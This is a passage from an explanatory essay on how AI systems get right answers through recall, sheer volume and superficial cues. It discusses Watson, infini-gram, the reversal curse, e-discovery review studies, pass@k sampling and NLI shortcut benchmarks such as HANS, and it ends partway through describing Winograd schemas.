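Someone who uses Book A is not adding, but Book A can't exist because it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, and common estimates for the observable universe are closer to 10⁸⁰. A partial book would be no use. Levesque thought 10²⁰ numbers was about the most that anyone could store in 2009, and the probability that a book with that many sums included a randomly chosen list would be 10²⁰/10²⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

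Book B is more like a pamphlet, with a table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque claims that a person who follows Book B really is adding, even if they have never heard of arithmetic. He also considers procedures with larger and smaller tables.

| What the person looks up at each step | Entries in the table |
|---|---|
| The whole list of twenty numbers (Book A) | 10²⁰⁰ |
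| Two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ |
| Two two-digit numbers | 10,000 |
| Two single digits (Book B) | 100 |
| Two binary digits | 4 |

Levesque counts every procedure except Book A as addition, although they all use some memorized answers. Unlike Book A, the other procedures break the problem into parts and combine the results, so they extend easily to longer lists. Book B would need perhaps one more page to handle any list of numbers, whereas Book A has no entries for lists with a twenty-first number.

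He concludes that any book for unrestricted conversation in Chinese would have to do much more than list replies, and that Searle would learn Chinese by memorizing it. The arithmetic rules out pure lookup for tasks with this many possible inputs, but his conclusion about Chinese is less well supported. Most people would agree that the alternatives to Book A are ways of adding, whereas nobody has a similar list of ways to hold a conversation. A system could recombine stored phrases by rules that work most of the time, without representing the situations the phrases describe.

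The probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁰ also assumes that someone picks the numbers at random. If visitors to the Summation Room always brought one of the same thousand lists, a table with a thousand entries would be enough. Real questions fall between these extremes, since people ask about presidents and capital cities much more often than about most other things.

### Watson

IBM built the Watson system to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants respond to clues on almost any subject. The first to press a buzzer may answer, and a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one wins. In February 2011, Watson beat two of the show's greatest champions, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600 (Markoff 2011, *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*).

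Watson had no internet connection during play. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, its stored sources included Wikipedia, dictionaries, religious texts, novels and plays. The developers expanded the collection with passages from related web pages. *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* says they didn't store the whole web because searching it fast enough would have taken a great deal of hardware, and because earlier experiments had found that adding sources indiscriminately could make answers worse.

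*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson answered a clue. In the first step, question analysis, it parsed the clue and looked for a word that gave the type of answer. In a clue about a chess "maneuver" that involves two pieces of the same colour, the type is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. Watson could also split a clue into parts. One clue was about the northernmost of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States. Watson could first look for the four countries and then for the one farthest north.

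In the next step, candidate retrieval, Watson ran many searches at once and pulled several hundred possible answers, such as article titles and names, from the results. For about 85% of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. This limited Watson's accuracy, because later steps could only choose among the candidates already found.

Watson then used quick checks to cut the list to about 100 candidates and searched for evidence about each one. More than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", one search returned the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted shared words would score Ford and Nixon almost equally, but one that compared grammatical and logical structure could identify Nixon as the one pardoned. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who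 became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into a single estimate of confidence. It had learned how much weight to give each score from practice questions with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold. If a clue is worth v dollars and a contestant has probability p of being right, answering gains on average

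p × v − (1 − p) × v = (2p − 1) × v

so, leaving the other players aside, it pays to answer only when p is above one half. Watson's threshold also depended on the state of the game. The Computing Community Consortium, an American organization for computing research, reports that Watson needed more confidence to answer when it was ahead and less when it was behind.

All this took two hours per question on a single processor. Spreading the work over about 2,500 processor cores cut the time to three to five seconds. In tests before the match, Watson answered the 70% of questions it was most confident about and got about 85% of those right. An earlier IBM system, adapted to the game for four weeks, had answered only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. Markoff reports that during the match Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds, and that in one round it beat the other players to it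 on 24 of 30 clues.

Watson's best-known mistake was in the category "U.S. Cities". It had to identify a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second-largest is named after a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, which was Watson's second choice, but it said Toronto. David Ferrucci, who led the project, later explained that Watson gave category names little weight because they are a poor guide to the answer on the show. According to Silicon UK's *Lessons Learnt As IBM’s Watson Wins At Jeopardy*, he added that several American towns are named Toronto and that the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League.

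Watson had the correct answer, Chicago, on its list, so the mistake was not due to missing information. A person who read "U.S. Cities" would normally rule out Toronto at once, but Watson treated the category as one weak piece of evidence among many. "We failed to deeply understand what was going on there," Ferrucci told Markoff. Watson's confidence in Toronto was only about 30%, so it probably would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue. But every contestant had to answer the final clue, and Watson had bet just $947.

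Watson did much more than Block's machine. It analyzed who pardoned whom, which is the kind of information that shallow understanding provides. But it didn't have to build a model of the pardon or work out its consequences, because someone had already written down the fact it needed to answer the clue.

### Matching text without a neural network

Infini-gram shows how much of a language model's own task, predicting the next token, recall can do alone. Liu and colleagues built it in 2024 and described it in *Infini-gram*. It has no neural network and no grammar. It searches about five trillion tokens of text for the longest ending of the prompt that appears there. If that ending is s, the probability that the next token is w is

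P(w | prompt) = count(s followed by w) / count(s)

For instance, if the longest match appears ten times and "car" follows it seven times, "car" gets a probability of 0.7. Searching trillions of tokens one by one would be too slow, so infini-gram uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. With this index, infini-gram can find a phrase in milliseconds, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

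Infini-gram correctly predicted the next token in human-written text 47% of the time, and more than 75% of the time when it could match a sequence of roughly 16 or more tokens. People reuse many phrases, names and quotations, and a program can use this repetition to predict text without understanding it.

Writing a whole answer is harder. If each token had an independent 47% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten right in a row would be 0.47¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,900. Infini-gram also has trouble with details that appear early in a new text. Suppose the prompt is the story about Ana's blue bag, followed by "Ana's keys are in the". The longest match might be just "keys are in the", which leaves out the story about the bag, and the most common continuation on the web might be "ignition".

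### How much a model can store

A neural language model stores what it retains of its training text in its weights, not in a searchable index, and the weights have limited capacity. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A model can predict such strings better than chance only by memorizing them, so how well it predicts them shows how much it has stored. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter.

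The largest models in that study had around 1.5 billion parameters. If the same figure holds for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, its capacity is

405 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 1.46 trillion bits ≈ 182 gigabytes.

Meta trained that model on more than 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, this is about 60 terabytes of text, over 300 times the estimated capacity. The model can't have memorized most of it word for word, even in compressed form, and the same weights also have to hold its grammar and general skills.

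Morris and colleagues also trained models on increasing amounts of ordinary text. The models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

Limited space is only one reason for imperfect recall. Watson could find the sentence about Nixon's pardon by searching for "Ford", "Nixon" or the date. A language model can't search its weights this way, so it may fail to produce a fact it has stored.

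### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Berglund and colleagues, gives a well-known example of this problem. They trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could complete the fact in the order they had seen, but not in reverse. In a test on real celebrities and their parents, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it might name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Tom Cruise as her son.

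The models could reverse the fact when it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic. Many researchers took the result to mean that training on "A is B" stores a link from A to B but not from B to A.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) offers a different explanation. A model may give a wrong answer because the fact is missing from its weights (an empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it (a lost key). A normal accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

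To tell them apart, Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and filtered the questions using web searches, and the researchers then checked them by hand. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

- Two questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. They supply the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, and the model has to continue the text or answer a question about it.
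- Four questions test recall without that text. Two are direct, asking where Oasis played its first gig, and two are reversed, asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
- Four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

The researchers tested 13 models, with and without "thinking", their term for a chain of thought. Each model answered every question eight times in each condition, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the 13 models, also graded the answers. When the researchers compared it with a grader based on GPT-5, the two agreed 98.2% of the time. If c answers to a question are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for the question is

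g = c / (c + i)

A model has encoded a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, which it always answers without thinking. It knows the fact if it scores above 0.5 on each of the four recall questions. These definitions give five categories.

| Category | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
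| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and still missed 11–12% with it. Among Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Recall improved much less consistently, and a growing share of the errors came from facts the models had encoded.

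Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited. Ordinary rephrasing made no significant difference for any model.

The size of the gap between encoding and recall depends partly on the scoring rule, because a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding questions but all four recall questions. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would count as having encoded 1 − 0.07² = 99.5% of the facts but as knowing only 0.93⁴ = 75% of them, even though it passes both kinds of question equally often. Results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller. The scoring rule also exaggerates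 the contrast between rare and popular facts. Comparisons that use the same rule on both sides, such as direct against reversed questions, don't have this problem.

Those comparisons confirmed that the reversal curse persists in a milder form. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In multiple-choice format, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and fail only at recalling it.

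This conclusion is slightly too strong. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check it using the direct link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, without needing a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The result still shows that the model has the fact and can use it, which is enough to distinguish a recall failure from missing knowledge.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and by 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. With thinking, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of those they hadn't encoded.

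Calderon and colleagues think the intermediate steps produce this improvement mainly by helping a model find what it has stored, much as a person with a name on the tip of their tongue may remember it by thinking about related things. A model might, for example, list bands from Manchester and check where each one started, which would resemble Watson's method of collecting candidates and then testing them. Deduction is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because each question asks for a single fact. It is also unlikely that the model simply varied its guesses more and sometimes hit on the right one, because thinking made correct answers more consistent.

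The study covers only fairly prominent facts from one encyclopedia, so other kinds of knowledge may have many more empty shelves.

### When recall is enough

Recall is enough when someone has already written down the answer and the question contains the right cues for finding it. Many questions about dates, authors, definitions and well-known events meet both conditions. Systems with a searchable store can handle obscure facts if the store contains the right document. A model that relies on its weights does better with facts that appear often in its training data and in the same order as in the question.

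Recall is also very useful for questions that have several parts. For a clue about the northernmost of four countries, Watson could look up the countries and their locations, and then needed only a simple comparison. Each added step leaves more for the system to work out and creates another chance to combine the pieces wrongly.

Recall is not enough when the answer depends on a new combination of details in the question. No document lists the sum of twenty random ten-digit numbers or the location of Ana's keys. A system can still guess correctly if the new case resembles familiar ones, but to be reliable it needs a way to work out the answer.

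Exams often mix these kinds of question. Herbert Chase, a professor of clinical medicine at Columbia University who worked with IBM after the match, told Markoff that medical education still had a "very memory-based curriculum". A system with excellent recall could do well on exams for such a curriculum but still fail with a patient who has a typical case of an illness and an unusual allergy to the standard treatment.

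## How speed and volume can compensate for limited understanding

A system that can't look up an answer may still find it by doing a lot of work quickly. It can read far more text than a person could, which helps when the relevant facts are scattered through a large collection. It can also make many attempts at one problem, which helps when a right answer is easier to recognize than to produce.

### Reading more than people can

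In American lawsuits, each side can request documents on particular subjects from the other, and a company may have to search millions of emails. Lawyers call a document responsive if it falls under the request. The completeness of a review is the share of the responsive documents that it finds. Its precision is the share of the documents it selects that really are responsive. (Search specialists call completeness "recall", but this has nothing to do with recalling stored information.)

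*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared software-assisted review with having people read everything. It used data from a 2009 exercise organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents matching invented requests.

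A University of Waterloo team, which included Cormack, handled four requests. The team first ran searches and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. It used these judgements to train a program, originally developed to filter spam, to rank documents by how likely they were to be responsive. People then worked down the ranking at about three seconds per document. The whole process took about 30 hours per request, whereas one person reading the entire collection at 22 seconds per document would need about 5,100 hours. The search firm H5 handled a fifth request, using many very narrow search queries.

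For the comparison, law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how well these reviewers would have done on the full collection. The teams could appeal the reviewers' judgements to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final. The corrected judgements were the answer key for scoring both the teams and the reviewers.

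| Subject of the request | Software-assisted: completeness | Software-assisted: precision | People alone: completeness | People alone: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
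| Football and gambling on it | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The software-assisted reviews were far more precise on average, although people read only 1.9% of the collection. The average difference in completeness was not statistically significant.

Reviewers don't have to be very careless to end up with a precision of only 5%. The figures for the first request imply that about 2,500 documents in the collection were responsive. Reviewers who found three quarters of them and wrongly selected just 4% of the other 830,000 or so would have about 5% precision. People make small slips at a steady rate, and in a huge collection these can outnumber the correct finds.

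Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that the reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of these plain errors and only 4% debatable. One reviewer had rejected an email whose writer would "be shredding 'till 11am", although the request was about destroying documents. Connecting that email with the request takes steady attention rather than deep understanding.

Critics objected to how the exercise produced its answer key. *On Some Selected Search Secrets* (2012), a blog post by the review software vendor OrcaTec, pointed out that appeals could lower the reviewers' scores but never raise them, and that a reviewer whose decisions nobody appealed received a perfect score. OrcaTec was responding to a different analysis of the same exercise, but the objection also applies to Grossman and Cormack's.

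The senior lawyers who decided the appeals could read the teams' arguments, so they may not have been impartial. When the organizers withheld such arguments the following year, the share of successful appeals fell from 78% to 38%. The 2009 answer key therefore probably favoured the teams. Grossman and Cormack had also picked, out of eleven teams, the two that seemed most likely to beat manual review. Their results are good evidence of how well software can perform when skilled people use it, but not of how well it typically performs.

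A later study, *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), avoided the appeals problem. An archivist who had classified 400,000 emails judged documents again more than two years later, without seeing his earlier decisions. Measured against his later judgments, a simulated software-assisted review would have been as complete as his original review and more precise, and he would have read far fewer emails.

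### Document review with a language model

In 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP compared a review tool based on a language model with a traditional review, in which older software chose documents for a team of people to read. The collection held 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence about compliance with the rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, not just mention opioids or sales. Recognizing such evidence takes some legal judgement.

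An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as responsive. The language model had found 87.7% of these with 28.6% precision, while the traditional review had found 64.4% with 39.2% precision. According to *Gen AI TAR*, by the legal-technology analyst Neil Cameron, the language model needed 18 hours of one lawyer's time, and the traditional review took 24 people a total of 1,123 hours.

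Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the comparison between the older software and the language model was unfair. The human team could reject documents that the older software had selected, but nobody filtered the language model's selections. With the team's judgements applied to both sets of selections, the older software finds 64% of the responsive documents and the language model 59.5%. Without filtering, the older software finds 97.2% and the language model 88%. The 97.2% is less impressive because the older software had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection.

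A machine-learning program that Cormack and Grossman had developed about a decade earlier is a better test of what shallow methods can do. Trained on 2,000 of the human team's judgements, it roughly matched the language model's results. Once the documents were in numerical form, training and running it took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. Its judgements also matched the expert's slightly better than the team's did, perhaps because it learned the team's general pattern without all their individual slips. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in their own method, and this was a single case, but the result suggests that a program can quickly apply a fairly subtle standard by finding documents similar to ones that people have already judged, though it relies on those people for the legal judgement.

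### Many attempts at one problem

A language model can also answer the same question many times. The answers will vary if the program picks each token at random according to its probability. If it always picks the most probable token, it will normally repeat the same answer, so extra attempts won't help.

Suppose each attempt at a question has probability p of being correct, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore

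pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts, and a 99% chance in 90. But the probability that all k attempts are correct, called pass^k, falls as k grows.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger set of n attempts, of which c are correct. The standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

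where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%. Putting c/n = 0.2 into the first formula would give 67%, and this simpler method gives an estimate that is too low on average. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) credits HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, with introducing pass@k and deriving an unbiased estimate of it.

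### Why the average success rate misleads

On a benchmark, p differs from question to question, so the pass@k for the whole benchmark, also called its coverage, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the questions. The average p is not enough to calculate coverage. If every question on one benchmark has p = 0.05, and on another half the questions have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, a single attempt scores 5% on both.

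| Attempts | Coverage if every p = 0.05 | Coverage if half have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 49.7% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Coverage on the second benchmark cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the model makes, because half the questions are ones it never solves. More generally, for a given average p, coverage is highest when every question is equally hard. When p varies, many attempts go to questions the model has already solved.

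Training can also change single-attempt accuracy and coverage in opposite directions, which is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports results for 1 to 256 attempts. Suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Reinforcement learning raises this to 40% on half the questions and lowers it to 0% on the rest. Accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 20%, but coverage with 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

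### Checkers

Repeated sampling became a serious method in programming, where a computer can test the answers. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each problem in a programming competition. It ran them on the problem's example tests, threw away the vast majority, grouped the rest by their behaviour and submitted at most ten. It ranked near the middle of the human competitors.

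*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) applied repeated sampling to SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from real software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so it must have had almost no chance on many.

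Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a regular curve as attempts increased. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives a formula of this kind:

coverage ≈ exp(−ζk⁻ᵅ)

where ζ and α are constants fitted to the results. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite scores would reach 80% only after about 24,000 attempts. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but it shows how expensive the last problems can become.

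Coverage counts a question as solved if any attempt gives a right answer, but someone or something still has to pick that answer out. Watson, for example, had the correct city, Chicago, on its list but answered Toronto. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states formally that sampling makes a good candidate more likely to appear, but that selecting it requires separate information about quality. A checker can provide that information, as test cases do for a program and proof software does for a formal proof.

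An imperfect checker will let some wrong answers through. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the checker wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, then 72% of accepted answers are right when p = 0.05, but only 5% are right when p = 0.001. Making more attempts raises the chance that some answer will pass the check, but it doesn't change these percentages. Wrong acceptances also severely reduced the human reviewers' precision on the Enron emails, where responsive documents were rare.

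People can also check a model's output, but a fluent model may persuade them of something false. After the Redgrave study's first round, the researchers showed the expert the language model's reasons for selecting documents he had marked as not responsive. According to Cameron, he changed his mind on 10 of 151 close calls and moved 6 more to "borderline". Nobody checked whether these changes were correct.

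### When majority voting fails

Without a checker, a system can choose the most common answer. This works if the model reaches the right answer more often than any other single answer, so the right answer can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. Voting is less useful for essays or long programs, because two good ones rarely match exactly.

Voting reduces random errors, but it makes accuracy worse when a shortcut leads the model to the same wrong answer on most attempts. In the cookie problem with the irrelevant sentence about children, suppose a model correctly answers 6 on 40% of attempts and follows the crude rule to answer 512 on the other 60%. A majority vote over 51 attempts would then be right only about 7% of the time. A reliable checker would almost certainly find a correct answer among those 51 attempts.

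*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that models often produced a right answer that was not chosen, even when a trained verifier helped with the choice. On a difficult set of geometry problems, doubling the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. The selection method closed about an eighth of the gap between majority voting and full coverage. The models were fairly small, and a stronger one would probably solve more of the problems on its first attempt. But when a model is often wrong, extra attempts help little without a good way to choose among them.

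### When a shallow system is good enough

Whether a shallow system is good enough depends on how often it makes errors, how serious they are, how much effort checking takes, and whether the errors are concentrated in the cases that matter.

Suppose a system gets a share e of cases wrong and each error costs C. If nobody checks its answers, errors cost eC per case on average. A check that costs v per case and catches a share d of the errors changes this to

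v + (1 − d)eC

Checking is therefore worthwhile when v is less than deC. The system is good enough if its total cost, including running costs, is no higher than the best alternative's. The same calculation applies to the alternative, since careful people are expensive and also make mistakes. Running costs can be substantial if the system needs hundreds of attempts, or if distractors make a reasoning model write longer chains of thought.

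The value of d is easy to overestimate. Cameron reports that in the Redgrave study, the human team's own quality check indicated that the review had found 100% of the responsive documents, when it had actually found 64%. If a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the software learned from that mistake, and the quality check couldn't detect it. A random sample judged by someone outside the process exposed the problem.

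The simple formula also assumes that every case has the same error rate and the same cost. If these vary, the average cost per case without checking is

(average e) × (average C) + Cov(e, C)

where the last term, the covariance, is positive when errors are more common on the costly cases. Imagine 1,000 documents, 10 of them crucial. Missing a crucial document costs $10,000, and any other error costs $10. A system that is 98% accurate makes 20 errors. If the errors fall at random, the expected cost is about $2,200. If they include all 10 crucial documents, the cost is $100,100, though the accuracy is the same.

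A shallow system might well make errors of the second kind. It will easily find an email that mentions shredding, but an email might instead ask a colleague to "take care of those boxes before Monday". Only a reader who knows what is in the boxes and that investigators arrive on Monday would recognize this as a request to destroy evidence. People with something to hide have a reason to write this indirectly. If a lawyer can identify the risky documents easily, for instance by selecting everything three executives wrote in one month, people can read those carefully and leave the rest to software. If identifying them takes deep understanding, a high average accuracy provides little reassurance.

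## Correct answers from superficial cues

A program that flags every email containing the word "shredding" will find many emails about destroying documents, but it will also flag one about shredding cabbage. The word is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without being the reason the answer is right.

A shortcut is a general rule, such as answering "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "never". A model can apply such a rule to sentences it has never seen, which it cannot do with memorized items, so researchers can test whether shortcuts or memorization explain its right answers.

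| What researchers do | If the model memorized the items | If the model uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Compare items that were in the training data with items that weren't | Accuracy is higher on items from the training data | Accuracy is about equal |
| Write new items with the same cue | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds up |
| Remove the cue but leave most of the text | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls |
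| Write items in which the cue points to the wrong answer | Accuracy falls, with no particular pattern | The model gives the answer the cue points to |

A model may also do both, which makes real results less clear-cut than the table.

### Answering without the premise

A classifier can often pick the right NLI label from the hypothesis alone. In 2018, two teams measured how often.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* used a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Given only the hypotheses, without their premises, it correctly labelled 67% of the test items in SNLI, the 2015 dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, and about 53% of those in MultiNLI (MNLI). Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural network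 and scored 69% on SNLI and 55% on MNLI.

To find the words that give a label away, Poliak and colleagues calculate

P(label | word) = count(word with that label) / count(word)

When three labels are equally common, a word unrelated to the label has a value of about 1/3 for each. A value near 1 means the word alone is nearly enough to predict the label.

The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses probably picked up habits from their instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave an example about two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence turned the dogs into "animals" and the field into "outdoors", the neutral sentence added a purpose (catching a stick), and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset. Negation words and "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, were signs of contradiction. So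 was "cat", probably because so many premises described dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, so sentence length was also a cue.

Even if a cue exists, models that can see the premise may not rely on it. To check, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that the models used the cues, though some hard items may simply be harder. The models also did far better than chance on the hard items, so they must have used the premises to some extent.

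Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, which creates a new shortcut. Deletion would also remove some items that test real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

The size of the problem varies between datasets. Poliak and colleagues tested ten and found that their hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six, but did no better on the other four. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system that used the premises (80.6%). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the cues, since hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on items the models wrote. Classifiers trained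 on one model's items worked better on other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some cues.

### Rules based on word overlap

A system that reads both sentences can still use a crude rule to compare them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for three such rules with a dataset called HANS.

| Rule for answering "entailment" | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
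|---|---|---|
| All the words of the hypothesis are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

One item has the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." Every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so the overlap rule answers "entailment". This is wrong, because the judge did the paying. If the premise is instead "The judge was paid by the actor", the rule gives the same answer, which is now right. Both premises contain the same words, so any system that ignores word order will give the same answer to both items and get exactly one right.

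McCoy and colleagues built HANS from 30 sentence templates, generating 1,000 items from each. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the items, so guessing scores 50%. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including the best known, BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test items. On HANS, BERT was nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't follow, BERT's accuracy averaged 16% on the items for the overlap rule, 4% on those for unbroken stretches and 16% on those for grammatical units. It scored 0% on items that only swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators."

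A score near 50% could come from random guessing, but BERT scored far below that because it was consistently wrong in the direction the rules predict.

The training data encouraged models to learn these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training items in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can get those right by adding another crude rule, without giving up the overlap rule.

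HANS was also hard for people. Crowd workers who passed simple control questions averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so they don't seem to have been following the same rules as the models.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, an increase of about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS. In a further experiment, they left some kinds of item out of the added data, and the improvement sometimes carried over to those kinds. But when the only passive premises added were ones that didn't entail the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on passive premises that did. It had probably replaced one shortcut with another, that passive premises never entail the hypothesis.

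BERT may have failed even though it could represent who did what to whom. Other tests had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires some ability to identify the subject. McCoy and colleagues think it had the necessary grammatical information, but that training on MNLI did little to teach it to use this information for inference.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to rule out shortcuts. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis wrote most of the test's published items.

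Levesque based the test on an example by Terry Winograd, the creator of SHRDLU: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here, "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't explain the difference, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of why a council might refuse a permit.

A pair of sentences must meet six criteria to count as a Winograd schema.

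1. The sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
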